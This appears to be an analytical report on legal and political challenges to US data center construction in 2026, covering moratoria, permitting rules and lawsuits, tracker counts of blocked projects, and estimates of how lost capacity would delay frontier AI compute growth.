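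On October 9, 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving new air and water permits for data centers until July 2027, as The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) reports. The pause includes federal permits that the state issues. Kotek had already halted data center construction on state land, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). While the pause lasts, opponents have no new air or water permits for data centers to appeal.

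The city of Umatilla might challenge Kotek's order. Umatilla has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's industry. Five of the six city council members voted in October to declare a state of emergency over the threatened loss of tax revenue and to authorize the city manager to pursue "administrative and judicial remedies". Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) identified no earlier case in which a municipality had threatened legal action over a statewide data center pause.

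### Local pauses before anyone applies

Local moratoria have spread faster than state ones. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* cites a tracker that counted at least 100. Many communities now act before a developer has proposed anything. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, gives several examples:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months on June 30.
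- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on June 16, after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring Minnesota town.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on August 3 without having received a proposal.
- Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium on August 10 that runs through 2031, because of its limited water supply.

An early moratorium is harder for a developer to challenge in court. A company that has not yet bought land or applied for a permit will struggle to identify a property right that the moratorium took away. The first challenge in Tennessee failed for this reason. Hill County, Texas, by contrast, faced a developer that had already invested in its project.

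The length of a moratorium also affects how easily it can be defended in court. In Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency, a 2002 case about building near Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium was not automatically a taking of property that required compensation. But it suggested that courts might view any moratorium longer than a year with special skepticism. Harpersville's six-month moratorium should therefore be easy to defend, while Independence County's five-year one could be much harder, especially if officials cannot show that they need that long to study the water supply.

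Some communities have gone beyond a temporary pause. San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers when it made them ineligible under its zoning rules. State senator Paul Bettencourt promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). San Marcos has a better argument than Hill County did, because Texas cities have zoning powers that counties generally lack. But a permanent ban is more vulnerable to a legal challenge than a short moratorium, because the city cannot defend it as time to study the issue.

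State legislatures can largely settle these disputes, because localities get their zoning powers from the state. South Dakota passed a law that stops the state from limiting local authority to regulate or ban data centers, MultiState reports. This weakens developers' claims that a locality exceeded its powers. But West Virginia barred localities from limiting data centers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. That leaves opponents there with few local decisions to defend or contest.

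### The proposed national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centers, but their bill has not become law. According to a summary by the legislative news site Legis1, a Congressional Research Service report of September 3, 2026, still listed a ban on new construction among the proposals before Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

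President Trump would probably veto such a bill. On August 31 he called data centers the "Golden Goose" and said communities that reject them would end up "backwards and poor", according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026).

If Congress passed a national moratorium, neighbors would seldom need to sue over new projects while it lasted, but they would still need to sue over noise or pollution from operating data centers. Developers would probably challenge the law, but Congress has a reasonable constitutional basis for it. Its power over interstate commerce likely covers data centers, and a ban on private construction would not require states to do anything.

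### What the July 2025 order changed

Trump began the federal effort to speed up permits with Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (The White House, 2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. The order tells agencies to identify types of projects that need no detailed federal review, and tells EPA to revise rules that slow construction. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, it also directs the Commerce Department to start offering financial support to qualifying projects (*Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach*).

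An executive order instructs federal officials but does not rewrite regulations. EPA and other agencies have to do that separately, and opponents can sue over each final rule. The main measures were at different stages in early December 2026:

| Federal measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14318, July 2025 | In force |
| EPA guidance on building before an air permit, September 2025 | Issued, but does not bind courts |
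| EPA's new definition of "begin actual construction", May 2026 | Proposed, apparently not yet final |
| EPA rule on when changes to an existing major source need a new permit | Final; an appeals court upheld it in July 2026 |
| EPA rule on state water quality reviews, December 2, 2026 | Final, but not yet in effect |

The order mainly weakens suits under the National Environmental Policy Act, which were already rare for private data centers and hard to win after Seven County. It has little effect on the zoning and state-law cases that have stopped projects. The new rules on air permits could affect more projects, because most sites with large gas plants need one.

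### What a developer may build before an air permit

According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026), the existing rule bars permanent work on any part of a major source that emits or could emit a regulated pollutant (an "emissions unit") until the source has its air permit. It is less clear how far the ban extends to the rest of the site.

EPA guidance issued on September 2, 2025, allowed developers to build the "core and shell" of a data center, including its foundations, steel frame and external walls, while the air permit was pending. Developers could not install turbines or generators, their foundations or the related piping. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* estimates that starting construction early could save months.

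In May 2026 EPA proposed to write this approach into its regulations, and apparently to extend it. In its announcement, EPA (2026) listed certain cement pads, wiring, piping and support structures that developers could install early because they emit nothing. The proposal would not change the requirements for the polluting equipment, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*. EPA had expected to finish the rule by September 2026.

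The proposal would not have made xAI's turbines in Southaven legal. Turbines emit pollution, so a company would still need a permit before installing a major source, and under EPA's January 2026 turbine rule even trailer-mounted turbines can count as stationary. Citizen suits over unpermitted turbines would still be possible, but the change would weaken suits in which neighbors try to stop work on the data halls because the power plant has no air permit.

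Developers who rely on the 2025 guidance take some legal risk. Judge Brown held that Mississippi's reading of its own air rules did not bind her, and another judge could treat EPA's guidance the same way. Even a final federal rule might not immediately protect developers in every state, because many state implementation plans have their own definition of construction. Neighbors can enforce that definition until the state changes it and EPA approves the change.

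Building early helps a developer even if the law is uncertain. If neighbors sue after the data halls are built, a judge may be reluctant to order them torn down. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on a site, state officials may also find it harder to refuse an air permit or insist on a different location.

Opponents cannot challenge the proposal in court until EPA makes it final. Environmental and health groups filed detailed comments on June 29, published as the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026). The Clean Air Act generally limits a later lawsuit to objections that someone raised during the comment period.

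Opponents' best argument may be the wording of the Clean Air Act, which forbids construction of a "major emitting facility" without a permit. They could argue that the facility includes the data halls, not just the turbines. EPA could answer that a building that emits nothing is outside the purpose of an air permit. Judges have to decide such questions for themselves, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024. EPA can still win. In July 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld its rule on changes to existing sources, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

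### Narrower state reviews of water permits

On December 2, 2026, EPA (2026) announced a final rule on Section 401 of the Clean Water Act. Under that section, a federal agency cannot permit an activity that may discharge into protected waters unless the state certifies it or waives its right to do so. A data center may need this certification if its developer fills a wetland or a new gas pipeline crosses a river.

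The new rule lets states judge only whether the discharge will meet water quality requirements. States must decide within a year, and they can no longer ask an applicant to withdraw and resubmit a request, which could restart the one-year period. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, which would be about February 2027 at the earliest.

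The rule strengthens a developer's case against a state that refuses certification for other reasons or takes too long. It also removes some of the grounds opponents could use to ask a state to refuse. It does not affect the water disputes in Tucson, which were about supply.

### Using federal land

The July 2025 order also directs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make land available for data centers. The Energy Department selected four of its own sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

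Developers can avoid many zoning disputes by building on federal land. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* explains that the Constitution gives Congress broad power over this land. A county usually cannot require a rezoning there, so opponents would have no rezoning to challenge over a faulty newspaper notice.

But a federal lease is a federal action, so it triggers the national environmental review that private sites usually avoid. Opponents could argue that the agency's study was inadequate, though Seven County would make that difficult. State pollution rules can also apply. In California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that federal law blocked the state from planning the use of federal land, but allowed it to require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest.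 A private data center on federal land would therefore probably still need an air permit for its turbines, and neighbors could sue if it had none.

Local governments have a financial reason to dislike data centers on public land, which AI Now says is exempt from state and local taxes. AI Now wants Congress to require developers to pay an equivalent amount.

### Can Washington override local zoning?

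The president cannot override a county's zoning of private land by executive order alone; that takes a federal statute or a regulation authorized by one. Trump has not tried to do so in his orders so far. A December 2025 order proposed federal preemption (replacing state law with federal law) for some state AI rules but excluded data center infrastructure. Snell & Wilmer's *Building in Arizona’s Data Center Boom* says this leaves zoning, siting, energy procurement, electricity rates, water use and noise to the states. The law firm warns that Congress, the courts or the Federal Communications Commission could still narrow this protection.

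Congress probably has the power to regulate where and how companies build data centers, since these are a vital part of the internet. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as a channel and instrument of interstate commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service report that Legis1 summarizes. But no court has decided whether Congress's power covers data centers. Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers*, reported in May that analysts expected complicated legal battles over the limits of federal authority.

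The wording of a federal law would matter because the anti-commandeering doctrine forbids Congress to give orders to state legislators or executive officials. Congress could not, for example, order Prince William County's board to vote for a rezoning, but it could give developers a federal right to build under certain conditions and make conflicting local rules unenforceable. Congress could also attach conditions to federal grants, if the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and leave states a real choice to refuse.

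Congress has limited local control over infrastructure before. Bracewell (2026), a law firm with energy clients, cites gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as examples. Federal regulators approve interstate gas pipelines, and a company with that approval can take the land it needs despite local objections. A similar system for data centers would make most local zoning suits pointless. Opponents would instead have to challenge the federal approval and its environmental review in federal court.

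Reason mentions a milder precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which lets local governments decide where cell towers go but bars them from effectively prohibiting wireless service. They must act within a reasonable time and support a refusal with written reasons and substantial evidence. Companies can sue governments that break these rules. If Congress applied this model to data centers, developers elsewhere would gain a claim much like the one Michigan law gave developers against Saline Township. Neighbors could probably still sue over faulty notice, because local boards would keep holding hearings and voting.

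The best-known federal proposals of 2026 do not go that far. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would reduce federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power, but it would not remove a county's zoning authority. The Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act would speed up energy projects that serve important AI sites, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence calls for faster construction of AI infrastructure, but it only makes recommendations to Congress.

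On June 11, 2026, Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Local Control Protection Act to shield municipalities from lawsuits by developers whose data centers they have refused. Bresnahan argued that small communities must otherwise approve projects their residents don't want or "drain their budgets" in court, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). Such a law might have let Saline Township keep its refusal. Like the proposed national moratorium, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

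## How much computing capacity the disputes have cost

No lawsuit has yet shut down frontier AI computing capacity that was already running. Lawsuits have helped end one very large project before construction began and have set back several smaller ones.

| Project | Legal ground | Planned power | Position in early December 2026 | Months lost | Trains frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis and Southaven | Air permits | 1,246 MW | Running | None visible | Yes |
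| Saline Township, Michigan | Exclusionary zoning (developer's suit) | 1.4 GW | Under construction | About 1 | Planned for OpenAI |
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Faulty public notice | 3–6 GW (estimate) | Cancelled | All; 31 months passed between approval and cancellation | Unknown |
| Sangamon County, Illinois | Zoning and procedure | 600 MW | Suit dismissed | None known | Unknown |
| Imperial County, California | Missing environmental review | 330 MW | Approval overturned | 12 or more expected | Unknown |
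| Project Blue, Tucson | Water refusal; suit over electricity agreement | 286 MW | Under construction, with air cooling | Unknown | Unknown |
| Iver, England | Missing environmental assessment | 90 MW | Developer accepted binding commitments | Up to 9 | Unknown |
| Google, Santiago | Effects on an aquifer | Unknown | Redesigned with air cooling | Up to 32, partly by Google's choice | Unknown |

The power figures are only roughly comparable, because some probably include cooling and others do not. For projects that faced other obstacles at the same time, the months lost are an upper limit on the delay the disputes caused.

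Only Colossus 2 and Saline have a confirmed link to a frontier laboratory. Together they account for more than 2.6 GW, and the only visible delay to either is the five weeks between Saline Township's refusal and the consent judgment.

### Why some suits won, and why one project ended

Opponents won in Virginia, California and Chile, and forced a concession in England. In all four places, they challenged an official approval before the data center was built, and they could use official records to show that the authorities had skipped or cut short a required step. Saline's developer could also point to an official record, the township's zoning map.

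The NAACP has also won important rulings against xAI, but the company's turbines were already powering computers when the NAACP sued, so only an injunction could restrict their use before the case ends.

A project can survive losing an approval if officials will approve it again and the developer will wait. The Digital Gateway lost the support of both. Google and the developer at Iver could meet the objections with a new cooling system or a contract, which cost far less than giving up their sites. In Imperial County, the outcome depends on whether the supervisors still want the project when the environmental report is ready.

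Amazon's proposed data center in Warrenton, Virginia, looks more like the Digital Gateway. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) lists it as stalled by a court order. In November 2024, voters had also removed every council member who supported it, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

### Three trackers and what they count

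The national totals in news reports come mainly from three trackers. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, searches local media, government filings, petitions and social media for projects that opponents have "blocked" or "delayed". It counts a project as blocked if officials refused it or the developer withdrew it in response to local opposition, and as delayed if it has missed its original timeline but the developer is still seeking approval.

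Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* values the projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion or more, though the same page also gives $152 billion. Fortune (2026) reported at least 48 such projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in that quarter alone. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the second-quarter total was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, but these were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

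The $64 billion reported for the third quarter of 2026 comes from a different tracker. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) attributes it to Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Relae counted 16 projects that stopped because of community opposition. Local governments formally denied seven and banned another four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch coincidentally published the same figure for projects blocked or delayed up to March 2025.

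The third tracker, Heatmap Pro, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter cancellations at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure.

| Period | Tracker | Projects | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | 48 or more | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
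| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 or more | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Not given | About $130 billion | Cancelled |

Adding up these rows would give a meaningless total. A project delayed for a year could appear in several of Data Center Watch's periods, and Relae's figure leaves out projects that are only delayed. The drop from 75 projects to 16 therefore doesn't show that opposition weakened. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae's own count rose from seven in the third quarter of 2025. It also values all the projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, probably a mistake for $271 billion.

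### What the totals leave out or overstate

Data Center Watch's first report classed some projects as delayed even though they were making progress. One was a $3 billion, 300 MW project in Powhatan County, Virginia, which the county had approved five months earlier. Another was a $750 million campus in Fort Worth that had won its zoning vote but still needed site plan approval.

A few large projects account for most of the dollar totals. In that report, the Digital Gateway made up $24.7 billion of the $46 billion delayed, and an Arizona project made up $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked. The Arizona developer announced a similar project nearby within months, but Data Center Watch counts such a replacement as a separate project, so the original stays in the blocked total.

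Carbon Direct's tracker has the same problem. The 46 projects that Gutierrez analyzed include Project Blue, which is now under construction. He values the projects at more than $170 billion combined, but that is the top of his estimated range of $137 billion to $172 billion. For some projects, the developers had announced no value, so the company estimated one using its own conversion rules.

The trackers also miss projects. Heatmap News reports that only about 60 percent of data center projects disclose their planned investment, and that early proposals are the least likely to disclose it and the most likely to fail. It therefore considers its total an undercount. The total probably understates what developers proposed, but it could still be far more than they would have built.

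Dollar values are also a poor measure of computing capacity. Fortune valued the Saline project at $16 billion, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. The later estimate of $56 billion, or about $40 billion per gigawatt, includes Oracle's equipment. At those rates, the $156 billion for 2025 could represent between 4 and 14 GW.

Direct counts of power are less complete but easier to interpret. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that opposition stopped 25 projects in 2025, with at least 4.7 GW of planned capacity. In Gutierrez's study, 15 projects disclosed their power demand, which totaled about 8.2 GW. If the other 31 were the same size on average, the total would be about 25 GW. That estimate could be too high, because developers of large campuses may be more likely to announce a figure.

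None of the published totals separates the effect of lawsuits from other causes. Gutierrez found that developers withdrew 20 of the 46 projects before a formal vote. Another 14 had stalled, a category that combines court orders with moratoria, unresolved rezoning debates and election losses by supportive officials. Relae's third-quarter breakdown has no category for courts. Most cancellations in these counts therefore seem to result from local politics, though a developer may also withdraw because it expects a lawsuit.

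Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies them. But its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, expects more of the disputes to reach court as opponents hire lawyers, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### How much was likely to be built

Developers have announced far more data centers than they are expected to complete. The research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of disclosed American projects at the end of 2025, up from 93 GW a year earlier. Only 33 percent of the 241 GW was under active development, the American Public Power Association reported. Ben Hertz-Shargel of Wood Mackenzie told Fortune (2026) in March that many of the remaining projects would never get built. Wood Mackenzie wrote in its summary that new entrants with speculative mega-projects increasingly dominate the market.

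Gutierrez's 8.2 GW is about 3 percent of the whole pipeline, or 10 percent of the roughly 80 GW under active development. The higher percentage applies only if all the stopped projects were serious, and many probably were not, because developers can announce a campus before they have money, customers or a power supply.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, June 2026) reported that cancellations and delays had barely changed SemiAnalysis's forecast. Over six months, the firm's estimate of the North American capacity that the largest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 moved by about 1 percent. Its estimate for colocation, in which companies rent space from a data center owner, moved by less than 5 percent.

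SemiAnalysis argues that opponents often stop speculative rezonings but rarely slow funded projects already under way. It puts Compass's withdrawal from the Digital Gateway in the first group, because such projects had ordered no equipment and would have delivered no capacity in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasting model to investors and has a commercial reason to criticize rival estimates, but its account fits the table of cases, in which neither frontier site has lost much time.

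But a forecast for the end of 2026 cannot measure the whole loss. Opening a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land, Knuhtsen and colleagues note. A data center whose rezoning failed in 2026 might have started running in 2030, so the effect of today's cancellations would appear mainly in later forecasts. They also wrote before the third quarter, when Relae and Heatmap Pro both recorded large numbers of cancellations.

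The frontier sites that Epoch AI tracks are much further along than most of the cancelled projects were. Microsoft's Fairwater campus and the Saline site should both be running in 2028. A lawsuit filed now would have little time to affect capacity before then unless the plaintiffs won an injunction or could still challenge the permits for a site's power supply.

Little data center space is available to rent in the meantime. In the main North American markets, capacity reached 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, while vacancy fell to 1.4 percent (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). CBRE, a real estate firm, now treats local approvals as a constraint alongside power and fiber connections.

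### Other reasons data centers open late

Many data centers would be late even without opposition. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects due to open that year, with 16 GW of new demand, and expected 30 to 50 percent to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the causes. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, even though a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

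*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports figures that the energy intelligence firm Currence published in July. They are so close to Sightline's that they should not count as independent confirmation. Currence also found that more than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 missed its completion date.

Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute these estimates. They say the true capacity under construction is several times Sightline's figure of about 5 GW, since the two largest technology companies alone were building more than that for themselves. They also argue that most of the projects counted as late had no realistic chance of opening in 2026. The two sides disagree more about whether to count such projects as delayed than about what is being built.

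Physical shortages exist on either account. In several metropolitan areas, a grid connection now takes 7 to 10 years. Suppliers quote lead times of three to five years for one small component that large transformers cannot be delivered without, and several major manufacturers have sold their main equipment lines three to four years ahead. Buyers of on-site power systems often have to pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to keep their place in the queue, which excludes developers with little capital.

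Ordinary construction problems also cause delays. The developer of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that late equipment and slow installation stretched this to 10 or 11 months, which was still fast for the industry. That delay, which did not involve a court, was about as long as the one at Iver.

Finance could become a larger constraint. Wood Mackenzie projected that the largest developers would raise their annual investment by $94 billion in 2026, 58 percent of the previous year's increase. It also said Oracle had gone deeply into debt to build its Stargate campuses. But CIO Dive reported that global data center investment passed $700 billion in 2025 and was on course to exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Developers would have spent the value of cancelled American projects over many years, so it is not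 a share of either annual total.

The longest documented delay to a frontier site, Oracle's 2.5 GW Stargate项目 Project Jupiter in New Mexico, involved permits and a pipeline. The project's backers planned two gas-fired power plants and asked the state to cap each one just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so that neither would count as a major source. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the regulators ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision by three months, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to amend its filings.

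Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and chose fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons a year but still need gas. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Environmental groups then intervened in the federal pipeline case, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, although in June Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver to customers in the first half of 2027.

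Local opposition contributed to Project Jupiter's delay, but so did the decision to depend on a single new pipeline. If the estimate is right, the delay will reduce near-term frontier compute more than all the lawsuits in the table combined, since the Digital Gateway would have taken many years to build.

### Turning lost capacity into lost time

When capacity grows quickly, even a large loss corresponds to a fairly short delay. Suppose total capacity multiplies by g each year and a fraction f of it is permanently lost. The industry then has only 1 − f of the capacity it would have had, and it catches up with its original level once growth has multiplied the remainder by 1/(1 − f). If d is the number of years this takes, then (1 − f) × g^d = 1, which gives

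d = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so g is 5. At that rate, permanently losing 10 percent of computing power causes a delay of 24 days, and losing half causes a delay of about five months.

Installed capacity may grow more slowly than this, because companies can also enlarge a training run by letting it run longer or by giving it a bigger share of their chips. The delay is longer at slower rates:

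| Share permanently lost | Fivefold growth a year | 3.3-fold growth | Twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 24 days | 32 days | 55 days |
| 25% | 2.1 months | 2.9 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 5.2 months | 7 months | 12 months |

The Digital Gateway's 3 to 6 GW equals 4 to 8 percent of the 80 GW under active development in the United States. Losing that share would mean a delay of 9 to 18 days at fivefold annual growth. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that the whole campus would have served AI and opened on the same schedule as the other projects.

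Gutierrez's 8.2 GW, about 10 percent of the active pipeline, would mean a delay of a little under a month, and the speculative total of 25 GW would mean almost three months. Most of those projects ended without a court ruling, so the lawsuits account for only part of either figure.

The formula also gives a rough upper limit for the Southaven case. Colossus 2 has 7.9 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks. Losing it permanently would set the total back by about 19 days, or less if the tracker misses some sites. xAI itself would be set back much longer, because it would lose its largest data center while its competitors kept theirs. For a single company, f is the share of its own capacity that it loses.

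These results assume that nobody builds the lost capacity elsewhere and that growth continues at the same rate. If companies do move their projects, the delay is shorter. If opposition makes every later project harder to build, the growth rate g falls and the delay gets longer each year. For example, if annual growth fell from fivefold to 4.5-fold, capacity would reach the level once expected after one year less than a month late, and the level expected after three years about two and a half months late.

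The formula is also unsuitable for a site that merely opens late. The shortfall lasts only until the site opens, and the owner may be able to install newer chips than it would have originally. Imperial County's review, for example, postpones 330 MW for at least a year but doesn't remove it from the total.

### Computing power and AI progress

AI can also improve without more hardware, because researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.8-fold a year.

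If this improvement continued regardless of hardware, it would combine with fivefold annual growth in computing to increase effective computing about 14-fold a year. Permanently losing 10 percent of hardware would then delay progress by about two weeks instead of 24 days, and losing half would delay it by about three months instead of five.

The two kinds of progress are probably linked, though. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a shortage could slow the discovery of better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that much of the measured gain in efficiency depends on scale and is far smaller for small models, so a laboratory with less hardware would benefit less from the same ideas.

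*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, examines how a lasting slowdown in computing growth would affect AI progress, measured by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The model assumes that spending on computing also drives better algorithms. Under that assumption, slower growth in computing slows the growth of task length proportionally, and the delays become substantial over several years. The model excludes the possibility of AI research accelerating itself through software alone, which would make hardware less of a limit.

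The research therefore gives more reason to expect a noticeable effect from a lasting fall in the growth rate than from the loss of individual sites, which is what the lawsuits decided so far have removed or postponed. To lower the growth rate, opposition would have to make building slower or more expensive almost everywhere, and SemiAnalysis's forecasts showed no sign of that by June 2026.

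## Whether blocked projects are built elsewhere

Blocking a data center slows the growth of frontier compute only if the chips meant for that site are installed later or never bought. If the buyer installs them in another county that same month, the neighbors have still kept the data center out, but the AI industry has as much computing capacity as it would have had anyway. Some developers have moved their projects or built smaller ones on the same land, and others have given up. Nobody appears to have systematically studied where the computing went.

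### Chips or powered sites

A data center needs chips and a site with enough electricity to run them, and the scarcer of the two limits how much computing companies can add. Suppose chipmakers can supply chips that draw C gigawatts in a given year, and developers can finish sites with S gigawatts of power. Companies can install only the smaller amount, min(C, S). If opponents block b gigawatts of sites, the loss is

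min(C, S) − min(C, S − b)

With 10 GW of chips and a block of 1 GW, the loss depends on how many spare sites there are:

| Powered sites before the block | Chips installed without the block | Chips installed after the block | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW | None |
| 10.5 GW | 10 GW | 9.5 GW | 0.5 GW |
| 8 GW | 8 GW | 7 GW | 1 GW |

Sites with electricity currently seem to be scarce. Only 1.4 percent of rental data center space in the main North American markets is vacant, which leaves little room elsewhere for chips meant for a blocked project. A broker quoted by Bisnow, a real estate news site, expected developers to pay a significant premium for Northern Virginia sites that already have all their approvals.

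Doubts about power supply can also end a project that officials have not refused. Eagle Rock Partners dropped a $6 billion, 1,000 MW data center in Christian County, Illinois, in August 2026. *Data center developer abandons plans for Christian County* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the company was worried about its planned electricity supplier, a natural gas plant that had not been built yet. Land is much easier to find than power. The writer Andy Masley estimates that all the data center buildings in 2028 will cover about as much ground as Disney World.

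A refused rezoning rarely takes away a site that already has power, because most refused projects are still plans. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, found that cancellations over public protest typically come while developers are acquiring land or seeking zoning and planning approval. In the American cases it described from early 2026, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure. Another customer on the same grid may be able to use the electricity a cancelled project would have drawn, although the utility may never build the lines it planned for that site.

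The eventual loss depends on how many other sites have power by the time the refused project would have opened. An injunction against the Southaven turbines would be different because Colossus 2's chips are already installed, and xAI would quickly need another power supply for them.

### What developers did after a defeat

In the clearest documented relocation, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024 after residents opposed the rezoning. Three months later it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support, according to Data Center Watch. NewsNation's *Cities starting to push back against data centers* reports that development there is proceeding.

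xAI's expansion into Mississippi is a weaker example. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes it as a project that moved across the state line after pushback in Memphis. xAI did put its second power plant under a different regulator, but it kept its Memphis data centers. The company added capacity in a new jurisdiction and gave up none in the old one.

Other developers kept their original sites. Project Blue's developer kept its land outside Tucson after losing the city's water. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a 50 MW project of up to 195,000 square feet in November 2024. Three months later, it proposed a 65,000-square-foot building on a part of the property that needed no rezoning, Data Center Watch reports. If the smaller building has the same power density, the site lost about two-thirds of its planned capacity.

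Older approvals can also protect a developer from a new refusal. Commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, refused in July 2026 to let Project Tango expand into a large AI data center, but Lopez (2026) reports in *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion* that construction continued under approvals from 2016. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, developers faced months of protest over a revised plan and returned to a 1.5-million-square-foot version that the township had approved in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Developers revert to 1.5M-square-foot data center proposal in Chesco* (2026).

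A developer that moves a project can meet opposition at the new site too. In 2025 Energy Storage Solutions proposed a $6.2 billion data center in Tarboro, North Carolina, on land already zoned for heavy industry, and met local resistance, as Data Center Frontier's *Community Watch* describes. The company then proposed a $19.2 billion campus at a business park in the same county. It dropped that plan too in the summer of 2026, after more opposition and talk of a two-year moratorium, according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026). Investor concerns also contributed to the decision.

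Land planned for a data center sometimes goes to another use. Amazon scrapped four planned data centers in Northern Virginia after a local backlash, and the site will become housing and mixed-use development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. Amazon probably won't build data centers on that site, but it could still build the capacity elsewhere.

What replaced the Digital Gateway is less clear. When QTS cancelled the project, it pointed to its other investments in Virginia, including $5 billion in the center of the state, according to Converge Digest's *QTS Drops Digital Gateway Data Center Campus in VA* (2026). QTS did not present the $5 billion as a replacement, and the sum is about a fifth of the $24.7 billion at which Data Center Watch valued the whole Digital Gateway. No replacement by Compass is documented either. Data centers could still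 return to the site, because the court left the county's 2022 plan amendment in place, as All Virginia News notes, but the county's board has since turned against such projects.

### What nobody has measured

Daniel Aldrich, a professor at Northeastern University, says, "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate." Northeastern's *Economist Snapshot* quotes him as saying that the fight over data centers is following the usual pattern for controversial facilities. He may be right, but the quotation comes with no data on where the developers went.

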